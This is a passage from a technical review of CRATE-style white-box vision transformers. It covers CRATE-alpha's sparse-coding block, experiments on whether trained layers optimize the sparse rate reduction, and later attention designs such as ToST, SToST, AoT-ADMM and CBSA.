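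The attention block's learned output matrix also belongs on this list. The derivation gives $U_k$ here, but Yu and colleagues replaced it with a free matrix because that made training much faster. With $U_k$ restored, CRATE-Base reached 63.3%, a drop of 7.5 points, which is nearly as large as the loss from removing the ISTA block.

### CRATE-alpha: a wider dictionary

CRATE-Large has more than three times as many parameters as CRATE-Base but is only half a percentage point more accurate on ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues identified the ISTA block as the bottleneck. They argued that a square dictionary may limit what the block can express, and that a single ISTA step with an orthogonal dictionary can be ineffective at making tokens sparse. CRATE-alpha changes this block in three stages and leaves the attention block unchanged.

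The first change makes the dictionary overcomplete, meaning that it has more patterns than a token has entries. $D$ becomes a $d \times 4d$ matrix, so the Base model has 3,072 patterns for tokens of length 768. Yu and colleagues had already predicted that overcomplete dictionaries would help CRATE scale. A code now has four times as many entries as a token, which rules out the warm start. The block instead starts from zero and takes two steps towards a non-negative code $A$:

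$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top Y - \eta\lambda),$$
$$A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_1 + \eta D^\top(Y - DA_1) - \eta\lambda\big),$$
$$Z = DA_2 .$$

The last line matters as much as the wider matrix, because it makes CRATE-alpha's block output a token rebuilt from the code instead of the code itself, which is what CRATE's original block outputs.

In the plane, a dictionary could consist of the two axes and their negatives, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. For the same token $(0.5, -0.3)$, with $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the first step gives the code $(0.4, 0, 0, 0.2)$, the second leaves it unchanged, and the output is $(0.4, -0.2)$. The output can keep the negative entry because the dictionary includes $(0,-1)$.

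This change still follows from sparse coding, but it is less closely tied to the sparse rate reduction. That objective penalizes nonzero entries in the tokens $Z$, whereas in this block only the internal code $A_2$ is sparse, and the output in the example has no zero entries. If the code reproduced $Y$ perfectly, the block would return its input unchanged. On this reading, the block is useful because it removes whatever the dictionary cannot represent with a few patterns, which is a form of denoising.

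The argument about $R$, however, becomes simpler because it needs no assumption about $D$. If $DA_2$ is close to $Y$, then $R(Z)$ is close to $R(Y)$. This holds even though a wide dictionary cannot satisfy $D^\top D \approx I$, since 3,072 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions.

Yang and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that overcomplete dictionary learning has a favourable optimization landscape. This work gives only limited support to CRATE-alpha, because CRATE-alpha learns its dictionary from a classification loss.

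### A separate output matrix and a skip connection

The second change gives the output its own matrix, $\widehat D$, of the same size as $D$:

$$Z = \widehat D A_2 .$$

With this change, the output no longer has to resemble $Y$, so neither the denoising interpretation nor the argument about $R$ applies. The classification loss does not require $DA_2$ to approximate $Y$ either. $A_2$ still has the form of a sparse code for $Y$, but training can turn it into any set of features that $\widehat D$ can use. Yang and colleagues justify the change by its effect on accuracy rather than deriving it from the objective.

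The third change adds a skip connection around the whole block:

$$Z = Y + \widehat D A_2 .$$

"Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision" interprets CRATE-alpha's sparse-coding block as finding sparse patterns in a token and then using them to refine it. This is a reasonable description, but it would fit almost any correction built from sparse features, and the paper doesn't state what quantity the step should reduce. ReLU now acts only on the sparse code, and a residual connection adds the block's input token back, as in a ViT.

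Yang and colleagues tested the changes cumulatively on Base models with 32 × 32 patches, which they pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The parameter counts below are for the dictionaries in one layer.

| Version | Output of the block | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | One-step code | 0.59 million | 68.5% |
| Overcomplete dictionary, two steps | $DA_2$ | 2.36 million | 73.8% |
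| Separate output matrix | $\widehat D A_2$ | 4.72 million | 75.8% |
| Skip connection | $Y + \widehat D A_2$ | 4.72 million | 76.5% |

The first change brings 5.3 of the 8.0 points and is the easiest to defend as sparse coding, but it combines several alterations, any of which could account for part of the gain. The dictionary has four times as many parameters, the algorithm takes two steps from a different starting point, and the output can contain negative entries again. The second change adds 2.0 points but doubles the parameters, so size may again have contributed. The skip connection adds no parameters, so its 0.7 points are easier to attribute to the change itself.

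### How close the block has come to an MLP

An ordinary MLP with its skip connection computes $Y + W_2\,\sigma(W_1^\top Y)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. If CRATE-alpha stopped after the first of its two steps, its block would compute

$$Y + \widehat D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top Y - \eta\lambda).$$

This is an MLP with $W_1 = \eta D$, $W_2 = \widehat D$ and the same fixed offset for every hidden entry. The matrices have the same shapes as those of a ViT, so the parameter counts are equal.

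The full block is distinguished by its second step, which adjusts the first code according to how well it reproduces the token, as the matrix $S$ does in LISTA. This adjustment needs two more multiplications by the large dictionary, which doubles the block's computation. With 16 × 16 patches, CRATE-alpha-Base takes 25.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.6 billion for ViT-Base. It still has fewer parameters (72.3 million against 86.5 million) because its attention block uses fewer.

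Yang and colleagues say their changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability, and Buchanan and colleagues also present CRATE-alpha as fully white-box. The second step is the main remaining basis for that claim in this half of the layer. The ablation includes neither a single-step version nor an MLP of the same width, so it does not show whether the sparse-coding form contributes to the accuracy or the extra width would have been enough.

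## What trained CRATE layers do to the objective

Cross-entropy training does not directly reward a CRATE layer for compressing tokens or making them sparse. Two groups have measured whether trained layers do so anyway, and their results seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found that trained networks improve two terms of the sparse rate reduction as the tokens move through the layers. Hu and colleagues found that training makes the full objective worse at almost every layer.

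### Compression and sparsity on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet-1K images through trained CRATE models. In each layer, they computed the compression term $R^c$ after the attention block, using that layer's own subspaces, and measured the share of nonzero token entries after the ISTA block.

In CRATE-Small, both averages mostly fall with depth, as intended, except in the last layer, where the share of nonzero entries rises. Yu and colleagues attribute this rise to the linear classifier that follows, which needs a mixture of features to predict a class. The other model sizes behave similarly, and models with more layers tend to improve both terms more effectively. An untrained network does not improve them effectively, but the improvement becomes much stronger during training.

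The sparsity result is good evidence for the design because the network learns to produce more zeros in its later layers, even though the loss contains no sparsity penalty. The presence of zeros alone would be weak evidence, since a ReLU also produces them in an untrained network.

The compression result is harder to interpret because, between successive measurements of $R^c$, the tokens pass through an ISTA block, two layer normalizations and another attention block, and the subspaces also change. The measured values can therefore fall even if every attention block raises $R^c$.

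In the earlier example with a single one-entry token, the attention block doubles the token from 0.5 to 1.0, which raises $R^c$ from 0.112 to 0.347. Suppose the steps before the next attention block shrink the token to 0.4. That block then doubles it to 0.8, which raises $R^c$ from 0.074 to 0.247. Both attention blocks made $R^c$ worse, but measurements taken only after attention would show it improving from 0.347 to 0.247.

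A direct test would compute $R^c$ immediately before and after attention, using the same subspaces both times. Hu and colleagues did this for their untrained stack of attention layers, and $R^c$ rose every time. Neither group reports this measurement for a trained network.

The scale of the subspace matrices $U_k$ also affects $R^c$. In a trained network, these are ordinary weight matrices, and their columns need not have unit length. If their entries get smaller in later layers, $R^c$ falls even if the tokens do not change.

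### Whether the subspaces stay separate

The derivation also assumes that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, or "incoherent". To check this in CRATE-Tiny, Yu and colleagues rescaled the columns of each $U_k$ to length one, picked four directions at random from each subspace and plotted the dot products between them. They found that the subspaces were approximately incoherent, and more so in later layers.

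Small overlaps are weak evidence that training has found distinct subspaces, because random directions also overlap very little. CRATE-Tiny's tokens have 384 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors of that dimension is typically about 0.05. Many small overlaps can also add up, as they do in the untrained dictionary $D$, so small individual overlaps are not enough for the derivation. The trend with depth is more informative, since chance alone would not make later layers more incoherent than earlier ones.

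### The same readings on ordinary vision transformers

In an appendix to their longer paper, Yu and colleagues repeat the measurements on ViT-Small and ViT-Base, because CRATE's trends would be weak evidence about its derivation if any deep image classifier showed them. They report that the ViTs do not optimize the sparse rate reduction, whereas both measured quantities fall from layer to layer in CRATE.

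Some of the difference in sparsity between CRATE and ViT may come from how the architectures are built rather than from training. A ViT block ends with a matrix multiplication and an addition, which almost never produce an exact zero, while a CRATE layer ends with a ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros. The two networks would therefore differ in their share of exact zeros even before training. Yu and colleagues also counted the ViT entries with absolute values below 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, but these counts depend on the overall scale of the tokens.

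The closest counterpart to CRATE's sparse code may be the hidden layer of the ViT's MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each entry. Yu and colleagues cite 2023 research on how sparse activations emerge in ordinary transformers, so learned sparsity may not be unique to CRATE.

The compression formula uses subspaces $U_k$, which a ViT does not have. A ViT has separate query, key and value matrices, and the appendix does not specify which of them, if any, replaces $U_k$. For this reason, Hu and colleagues consider the objective not properly defined for standard transformers.

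Token norms could also affect the comparison. A ViT's skip connection carries the unnormalized token forward, and every block adds to it, so token norms can grow with depth and raise $R^c$. CRATE's skip connection starts from the normalized token, which prevents this build-up. Rescaling all tokens to the same norm before computing $R^c$ would remove this difference.

### The full objective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

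Hu and colleagues combined all three terms of the objective into a single number, which they call the SRR measure:

$$\lambda\|Z\|_0 + R^c(Z \mid U_1,\dots,U_K) - R(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The measure is the sparse rate reduction with its sign reversed, so lower values are better. The experiments used the released version of CRATE and three variants with different attention blocks, all 12-layer networks of CRATE-Tiny's size trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The measure was computed on the training images, at the output of each layer and at several stages of training.

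Before training, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. The layers can therefore improve the objective for most of the network's depth even with random matrices.

All four versions behaved this way, including the one whose attention block raises $R^c$ when tested alone. The fall therefore doesn't depend on the attention step working as derived. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA block also compresses the tokens, but they leave this to future work. A rough calculation makes the idea plausible. If the entries follow a standard normal distribution, ReLU reduces their variance from 1 to about 0.34, and tokens that are less spread out take fewer bits to store. But this also lowers the spread term $R$, so it may not improve the whole objective.

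Training then raised the measure at every layer, with a rare exception in the last few layers of one variant, so the objective got worse as the networks learned to classify. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, and that training counteracts this. If they are right, a network can classify well only by doing somewhat worse on the objective from which its layers were derived.

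The result may also depend heavily on $\lambda$. For an image with 196 tokens of dimension 384, as in the attention-only test, the sparsity penalty is about 3,760 if half of the entries are nonzero. With the constants from these experiments, orthonormal subspaces, and tokens with the norm that layer normalization produces, $R^c$ is at most about 1,010 and $R$ at most about 760. The measure could then mostly reflect the number of nonzero entries. The published plots show only the total, and separate curves for the three terms would show which terms get worse with training.

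### How both reports can hold

Yu and colleagues describe how their measurements change with depth in a trained network, whereas Hu and colleagues describe how the value at a given layer changes during training. For example, a quantity might be 10 at every layer before training, and afterwards fall from 20 at the first layer to 12 at the last. Training would then have made the quantity decrease with depth while raising it at every layer.

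The groups also measured different quantities. Yu and colleagues did not report $R$, which neither block of the layer is designed to increase. If training improves the two terms they did report but lowers $R$ by more than the combined improvement, the full objective gets worse.

The groups may disagree about untrained networks because they measured at different points in the layer. Yu and colleagues computed $R^c$ right after attention, which can raise it, while Hu and colleagues measured after the ISTA block, whose ReLU may bring it back down.

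Finally, the networks were trained differently. One group trained several sizes of CRATE on ImageNet-1K, and the other trained small models on much smaller datasets with a different optimizer. These explanations are compatible, but neither group tested them. Recording all three terms before and after every block of the same trained network would show which ones matter.

In trained CRATE models, tokens become sparser with depth and measured $R^c$ falls, but it is unclear whether the attention step causes that fall. These results do not yet show that trained layers optimize the sparse rate reduction. There is no evidence that training improves the objective as a whole, and on CIFAR training made it worse.

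### Four versions of the attention block

The variants that Hu and colleagues trained differ in how they use the output of attention to update the tokens. The outputs of the six heads together form a vector of the same length as the token. The layer multiplies this vector by an output matrix, then adds the result to the token or subtracts it.

CRATE-C, for "conceptual", follows the published formula, with $[U_1,\dots,U_K]$ as its output matrix. CRATE-N reverses the sign, so it subtracts the result. CRATE-T adds the result but transposes the output matrix. The released CRATE also adds the result but uses a learned output matrix, $W$.

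Hu and colleagues also tried two controls on CIFAR-10. One used a random output matrix that stayed fixed during training, and the other used the identity matrix, which leaves the heads' outputs unchanged.

| Version | Output matrix | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | $[U_1,\dots,U_K]$ | 3.94 million | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Random control | Fixed random matrix | 3.94 million | 80.7% | not reported |
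| CRATE-N | $[U_1,\dots,U_K]$, subtracted | 3.94 million | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Identity control | Identity | 3.94 million | 83.2% | not reported |
| CRATE-T | $[U_1,\dots,U_K]^\top$ | 3.94 million | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Released CRATE | Learned $W$ | 5.71 million | 86.7% | 62.4% |

The version that follows the formula is the least accurate. Even a random matrix that never learns anything beats it by almost four points.

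Correcting the sign adds 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that following the objective more faithfully improves performance. But transposing the matrix, a change that does not follow from the objective, adds 8.6 and 17.2 points.

The transposed matrix acts on the heads' coordinates as if they were the coordinates of a token. Suppose the only token is $(1, 0)$ and the two subspaces are the lines at 45 and 135 degrees. The derived output matrix combines the heads' results back into $(1, 0)$, while the transposed matrix turns them into $(0, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the original token.

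A different output matrix may work because it changes the direction of the update. In CRATE-C, if a token attends mostly to itself, the block adds a near copy of the token, and the next layer normalization removes most of the effect. If the token attends evenly to all the others, the block adds their average and makes the tokens more alike. A different output matrix can put the averaged information in a new direction, where later blocks can distinguish it from what the token already contained. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why even the random and identity matrices do better than the derived one.

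CRATE-T has as many parameters as CRATE-C but closes about nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between CRATE-C and the released model on both datasets, so the released model's extra parameters are not the main reason for its higher accuracy. Most of the gain seems to come from dropping the derived output matrix. In a conference poster, Hu and colleagues conclude that the sparse rate reduction can guide the design of such networks but is "not necessarily principled".

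These are small models trained on small images, but the ImageNet ablation of the output matrix suggests the same conclusion. The learned matrix accounts for a substantial part of the accuracy, although Yu and colleagues introduced it in their first CRATE paper for "implementation simplicity".

Because the released network learns $W$, the plus sign in the formula doesn't determine whether the trained block compresses the tokens. Training could set $W$ to $-[U_1,\dots,U_K]$, which would turn the layer into CRATE-N, or to the transpose, which would turn it into CRATE-T. Comparing the learned $W$ with the subspaces would help to show whether the block compresses, but neither group reports such a comparison. The falling $R^c$ on ImageNet also cannot confirm the derived attention step, because the networks in that experiment used a learned $W$.

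### Predicting how well a network generalizes

An objective can be useful even if training does not optimize it. Hu and colleagues tested whether the SRR measure predicts the generalization gap, the difference between a network's loss on validation images and on training images.

They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of the four versions, two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths and two dropout settings. (Dropout randomly switches off part of the network during training.) They used no data augmentation and stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. For each network, they averaged the SRR measure over the layers and compared the average with the gap.

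The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the network with the higher measure in a pair also has the larger gap. Tau is 1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if it never does, and around 0 if there is no relationship. For the 32 networks of width 384, tau for the SRR measure was 0.445, which means that it ranked about 72% of the pairs correctly, ignoring ties. The best of the other measures tested reached 0.415 and was based on the margin, which is how far a network's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the other classes. At width 768, tau was 0.407 for the SRR measure and 0.337 for the best other measure, which estimates how flat the loss is around the trained parameters.

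The advantage is less consistent when only one setting varies at a time. At width 384, the SRR measure was best at ranking the four versions of CRATE, with a tau of 0.714, but its tau for batch size was slightly negative (−0.067). At width 768, its tau for the four versions fell to 0.375, below the flatness measure's 0.573. The flatness measure also had the higher average over the four settings at this width, 0.409 compared with 0.313.

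Hu and colleagues describe a stronger correlation as a stronger causal relationship, but the experiment doesn't establish causation because the four versions differ in more than their SRR values, and the output matrix could affect both the measure and the gap. The networks used layer normalization during training, but Hu and colleagues removed it when they computed the measures, so the SRR values were not computed on the tokens that the trained networks normally produce.

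The correlation is compatible with the finding that training raises the measure, because a small generalization gap does not imply high accuracy. An untrained network has almost no gap because it does equally badly on training and test images.

### Adding the objective to the loss

Changing the SRR measure during training is a more direct test of causation. Hu and colleagues added the measure to the cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.001, the best of five they tried. Computing it at every layer took too much compute, so in the main experiment they used only the last layer. They also blocked the added term's gradients from reaching earlier layers.

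Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but most gains were very small. CRATE-C gained the most, 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. The released CRATE gained 0.12 points on each dataset, and CRATE-T gained 0.03 and 0.10. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a gain of 0.03 points means three more images classified correctly. The results table has one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so chance could explain the smallest gains.

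The choice of layer also mattered. For the released CRATE on CIFAR-10, using the second or fourth layer instead of the last raised the gain to 0.36 points. For CRATE-N, using the sixth layer lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Picking a layer at random during training lowered the accuracy of all four versions, by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

Even the successful runs may not have tested the whole objective. The sparsity penalty counts nonzero entries, and that count stays constant under almost any small change to the parameters, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. As the formula is written, only the two coding rates can influence training, so any gain would come from rate reduction.

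Hu and colleagues limit their conclusions about generalization to the CRATE family and acknowledge that their experiments are too small to settle whether the sparse rate reduction is a sound design principle. They also list as a limitation that CRATE-N is less accurate than CRATE-T, although they consider CRATE-N more faithful to the objective.

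## Later designs that rework the attention step

CRATE's attention step compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. The step is also only a loose approximation of a gradient step on the compression term. Several later designs return to the derivation to change one or both of these properties.

### Token statistics instead of pairwise comparisons

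Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Token Statistics Transformer*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, return to a compression term with groups, as in ReduNet, but let tokens belong to groups by degrees. Let $\pi_{jk}$ be the probability that token $z_j$ belongs to group $k$, and let $n_k = \sum_j \pi_{jk}$. With $c = d/\varepsilon^2$, the compression term is

$$R^c(Z,\Pi) = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\log\det(I + cM_k), \qquad M_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi_{jk}\,z_jz_j^\top .$$

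The diagonal entries of $M_k$ are the mean squares of the coordinates within the group. The other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. If we choose axes along the group's principal directions, these other entries vanish, and the log-determinant becomes a sum of ordinary logarithms. For any other perpendicular axes, the sum is at least as large. With the axes as the columns of $U_k$, this gives an upper bound:

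$$\log\det(I + cM_k) \le \sum_i \log(1 + c\,s_{ki}), \qquad s_{ki} = (U_k^\top M_kU_k)_{ii}.$$

Finding the principal directions of every group in every image would be slow. The Token Statistics Transformer (ToST) instead learns the axes in training and takes a gradient step on the bound:

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j - \frac{\tau}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{jk}\,U_kD_kU_k^\top z_j, \qquad D_k = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{c}{1 + c\,s_{ki}}\right),$$

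where $\tau$ is the step size. The layer measures how far each group spreads along each axis, then shrinks the tokens most along the axes where the group barely spreads. The exact gradient of CRATE's compression term has the same effect. Tokens influence one another only through the statistics $s_{ki}$ and never through a direct comparison.

The memberships are the softmax weights from the denoising argument for CRATE, and they depend on the squared lengths $\|U_k^\top z_j\|^2$. ToST weights its heads by these memberships, but CRATE's attention does not.

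One head with $p$ axes needs time proportional to $pn$ and memory proportional to $p$, compared with $pn^2$ and $n^2$ for standard attention. In Wu and colleagues' measurements on 12 attention layers with 10,000 tokens, ToST ran about ten times as fast as a ViT and used almost 100 times less memory.

The earlier example of two unit-length tokens 60 degrees apart shows what is lost by using the bound. The tokens form one group whose subspace is the plane, and the constants are the same as before.

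| Update | Angle | $R^c$ | $R^c$ after rescaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60° | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ToST, axes along the principal directions | 51° | 0.437 | 0.642 |
| ToST, one axis along a token | 58° | 0.432 | 0.656 |

The bound is tight when the axes lie along the principal directions, and the step then equals the exact gradient step. With the other axes, the tokens shrink about as much, but the angles between them barely decrease. Both versions lower $R^c$, while CRATE's update raised it to 1.26 before rescaling.

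### ToST in practice

The trained network relaxes several of these conditions. Its axes need not be perpendicular, and a learned matrix replaces the $U_k$ on the output side. The code keeps the minus sign, but, as in CRATE, the learned matrix can reverse it.

Wu and colleagues measured the bound at the output of each attention layer in ToST-Small, using 500 training and 500 validation images from ImageNet-1K, and found that it mostly falls with depth. As with CRATE, a direct test would compare the bound before and after the same attention step.

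ToST also replaces CRATE's sparse-coding block, ISTA, with an ordinary MLP. On CIFAR-10, the MLP version reached 91.2% accuracy and the ISTA version 87.4%. The membership formula includes a normalization that isn't in the derivation, and removing it lowered the MLP version's accuracy to 85.2%.

The main comparison uses ImageNet-1K, without extra training data. XCiT is an earlier transformer that compares feature channels across the image instead of tokens. ToST reuses most of XCiT's other parts, including two final layers in which the class token uses standard attention over the patches.

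| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-1K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ToST-Tiny | 5.8 million | 67.3% |
| ToST-Small | 22.6 million | 77.9% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 79.8% |
| XCiT-Small | 24.9 million | 80.5% |
| ToST-Medium | 68.1 million | 80.3% |
| XCiT-Medium | 80.2 million | 81.5% |
| ViT-Base | 86.6 million | 81.8% |

Wu and colleagues trained the ToST and XCiT models for 400 epochs, after removing the XCiT module that mixes neighbouring patches. They took the ViT results from earlier work. ToST-Small trails ViT-Small by 1.9 points at about the same size, a small loss for a layer that does not compare pairs of patches.

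The performance gap is larger for language. A 110-million-parameter ToST reached a cross-entropy of 3.20 on the OpenWebText dataset, compared with 2.84 for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. A 304-million-parameter ToST reached 2.88, still slightly worse than GPT-2. Wu and colleagues did not tune the training settings for ToST, so some of the gap may be avoidable. At 8,000 tokens, the smallest ToST took 46% of GPT-2's time and used 24% of its memory.

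### Tightening ToST's bound

ToST's statistics do not measure how coordinates vary together. *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (Zhou and Yang, 2026) gives an example of two inputs whose features have the same mean squares but are correlated in only one of the inputs. With the same axes and memberships, ToST applies the same shrinkage to both.

The SToST network divides the $p$ axes of each head into small groups, for example pairs, and keeps the full matrix of second moments within each group. For each group, its bound uses the logarithm of one small determinant instead of a separate logarithm for each axis, and the gradient step inverts a small matrix instead of dividing by single numbers. By a classical inequality for determinants, this bound is never looser than ToST's, and it is strictly tighter whenever two coordinates in the same group are correlated. In the two-token example,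 a single pair covers the whole plane, so SToST takes the exact gradient step whichever axes it uses.

If the groups have at most $B$ axes, each head needs on the order of $npB + pB^2$ operations, which is still linear in the number of tokens. In practice, the small matrix computations run slower than expected from this count.

| Test | ToST | SToST with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (5.5 million parameters) | 86.42% | 86.81% |
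| CIFAR-10 training time | 17.1 minutes | 34.7 minutes |
| WikiText-2 perplexity (110 million parameters) | 326.1 | 318.9 |
| WikiText-2 training time | 15.3 minutes | 22.6 minutes |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Each figure comes from one training run from scratch on the dataset named. The CIFAR-10 gain is 39 more correctly classified images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. Zhou and Yang also say the runs do not establish a general advantage.

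Their analysis of what one can prove from such a bound is more useful than the pilot results. Lowering an upper bound lowers the coding rate only under further conditions. The standard argument requires the bound to equal the rate at the current tokens. For ToST, this means that the learned axes must match the principal directions of that image. The gradient is also computed with the memberships held fixed, although they depend on the tokens.

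To bound the original rate with $p < d$ axes, Wu and colleagues assume that $U_k$ covers every direction in which group $k$ has tokens. But a softmax gives every token some weight in every group, so strictly speaking each subspace would have to contain all the tokens. Using all $d$ axes would remove this problem but make the memberships useless, because every $\|U_k^\top z_j\|$ would equal the token's length. Zhou and Yang offer a correction that adds the tokens' squared length outside each subspace to the bound.

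In *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) change a different part of ToST. They argue that ToST's encoding is redundant because the same matrices $U_k$ determine both the memberships and the axes for compression. They separate the memberships from the subspaces, then use the memberships to learn sparse subspaces from one full space. Their attention is still linear in the number of tokens, and using it in ToST raised accuracy on visual tasks by 1.08% to 1.45% across model sizes.

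### Networks without an MLP

*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps CRATE's attention and removes the other half of the layer. It uses the same model of noisy tokens as CRATE's denoising argument and treats each layer as one denoising step. Each layer consists of MSSA with a skip connection, and the network uses layer normalization less often than a standard transformer. Its computation still grows quadratically with the number of tokens.

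A theorem guarantees that the layers remove noise if the subspaces are known, but a real network has to learn them through backpropagation. Like the similar theorem in Buchanan and colleagues' textbook, this one concerns the signal-to-noise ratio, not $R^c$, so the sign objection does not apply to it.

*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, from August 2026, removes the MLP in a different way. It keeps the sparse rate reduction but moves the spread term $R$ from the architecture to the training loss. LeJEPA is a method for training without labels. One part of its loss makes the embeddings of different views of an image similar, and another pushes the embeddings of many images towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which spreads them evenly in all directions. The paper proves that, for a fixed total variance, equal variance in every direction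 both maximizes the coding rate $R$ and minimizes the part of the LeJEPA loss that depends on the covariance.

However, the two terms apply to different vectors. In CRATE, $R$ measures the spread of the tokens within one image, while LeJEPA's term spreads out the embeddings of a batch of images, with one embedding per image. LeJEPA would not penalize all the tokens of an image collapsing to a single vector, as long as different images collapsed to different vectors.

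The layers handle the remaining two terms, compression and sparsity, with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The method keeps a second copy of the tokens, $V$, which has to be sparse, and a matrix $W$ that accumulates the disagreement between the two copies. One layer computes

$$Z_{\text{next}} = a\,Z + b\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z) + e\,(V - W),$$
$$V_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Z_{\text{next}} + W - \theta), \qquad W_{\text{next}} = W + Z_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{next}} .$$

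The learned coefficients $a$, $b$ and $e$ are always positive and sum to one. The coefficient on the token is therefore below one, which restores the pull towards zero that CRATE dropped and partly answers the sign objection. In the two-token example, an update of this form lowered $R^c$. The attention term still relies on CRATE's Neumann and softmax approximations.

The table below shows results for Base models. Each network trained without labels on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs, and a linear classifier then used its frozen features. AoT-ADMM is the new network, under the name used in its paper, and AoT is the 2025 network.

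| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AoT | 14.35 million | 84.20% | 57.48% |
| AoT-ADMM | 14.36 million | 88.88% | 63.54% |
| CRATE | 21.44 million | 89.18% | 63.56% |

AoT-ADMM nearly matches CRATE with a third fewer parameters. The paper reports a reduction of about 31%, but its parameter counts give 33%. AoT-ADMM also needs less than half the computation, 0.50 billion operations per image compared with 1.22 billion. The higher CIFAR accuracies given earlier for these two networks come from pre-training on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuning the whole network, not only a linear classifier.

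The saving matches the size of the dictionaries that the derivation removes. The remaining count suggests that each layer has a second full matrix besides $[U_1,\dots,U_K]$, probably a learned output matrix like CRATE's. If so, training can again change the direction of the attention update.

CIFAR may be too easy to show what the missing block contributes. Another experiment in the same paper replaced every MLP in a pre-trained ViT-Small with a bare ReLU, then trained the model further with a teacher network. The modified model reached 93.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.58% for the original. On ImageNet-1K, however, replacing CRATE's small ISTA block with a full MLP raised accuracy by five points.

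### Compressing a few representatives

*Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention* (Wen, Huang and Li, 2025) reduces the computation by compressing a small set of representative tokens and passing the changes on to the rest. In subspace $k$, the $m$ representatives are weighted combinations of the tokens, $B_k = A_kS_k$, where $A_k = U_k^\top Z$ holds the tokens' coordinates, as before, and $S_k$ is an $n \times m$ matrix of weights. The new objective replaces the tokens' compression term with $\sum_k R(B_k)$ and requires each $R(B_k)$ to stay within a tolerance of $R(A_k)$.

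With the weights held fixed and $\beta' = p/(m\varepsilon^2)$, the gradient with respect to the tokens is

$$\beta'\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_k\,\underbrace{B_k(I + \beta' B_k^\top B_k)^{-1}}_{\text{contract}}\;\underbrace{S_k^\top}_{\text{broadcast}} .$$

The first part determines how the representatives should move, and $S_k^\top$ distributes this movement among the tokens in proportion to their weights. Wen, Huang and Li call the layer contract-and-broadcast self-attention (CBSA).

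In practice, the layer starts by averaging neighbouring patches into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 initial representatives. These attend to all the tokens, and the resulting attention weights become $S_k$. The layer does not check whether the representatives' coding rate stays within the tolerance. For a fixed number of representatives, the cost is linear in the number of tokens. With one representative per dimension of the subspace, the layer needs less computation than MSSA once there are more than $2p$ tokens (typically 128).

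The inverse here is only $m \times m$, but Wen and colleagues still replace it with a softmax, as Yu and colleagues did in CRATE. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this reverses the sign, citing Hu and colleagues' analysis, and leave the correction to a learned step size that can be positive or negative. In the published code, each head has its own step size, which starts at a random value, so about half the heads initially add the attention output and the other half subtract it. The result then passes through a learned output matrix.

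This lets the network either compress or expand, so the derivation no longer predicts which it will do. Wen and colleagues measured CRATE's compression term in their trained networks and found steady compression in the later half of nearly all models, but expansion in early layers. They call the early expansion a "known unknown".

The most informative experiment on CBSA compares four kinds of attention in otherwise identical networks. All the networks use ISTA blocks and a convolutional first layer, and were trained on ImageNet-1K for 150 epochs. Agent attention, an earlier design, amounts to CBSA without the contraction step. The Tiny CBSA network has 1.8 million parameters and the Small one has 6.7 million.

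| Attention | Tiny | Small |
|---|---|---|
| MSSA (CRATE) | 64.7% | 72.1% |
| Agent attention | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| CBSA | 63.2% | 71.4% |
| TSSA (ToST) | 61.2% | 68.5% |

At the Small size, CBSA scores 0.7 points lower than MSSA while computing 1.1 million pairwise similarities instead of 2.8 million. But removing the contraction, which is the step that comes from the gradient of the coding rate, slightly raises accuracy at both sizes in this test.

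In the paper's main comparison, the 6.7-million-parameter CBSA network scores 71.4%, one point below a 22.1-million-parameter ViT-Small. That ViT is a weak baseline, since ViT-Small scored 79.8% in the ToST comparison. The 25.7-million-parameter Base version of CBSA reaches 73.4%, compared with 70.8% for CRATE-Base, but CRATE-Base uses a linear first layer. The Small MSSA network in the same table, which has a convolutional first layer, also beats CRATE-Base, so CBSA itself probably does not explain the advantage.

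### Separating signal from noise

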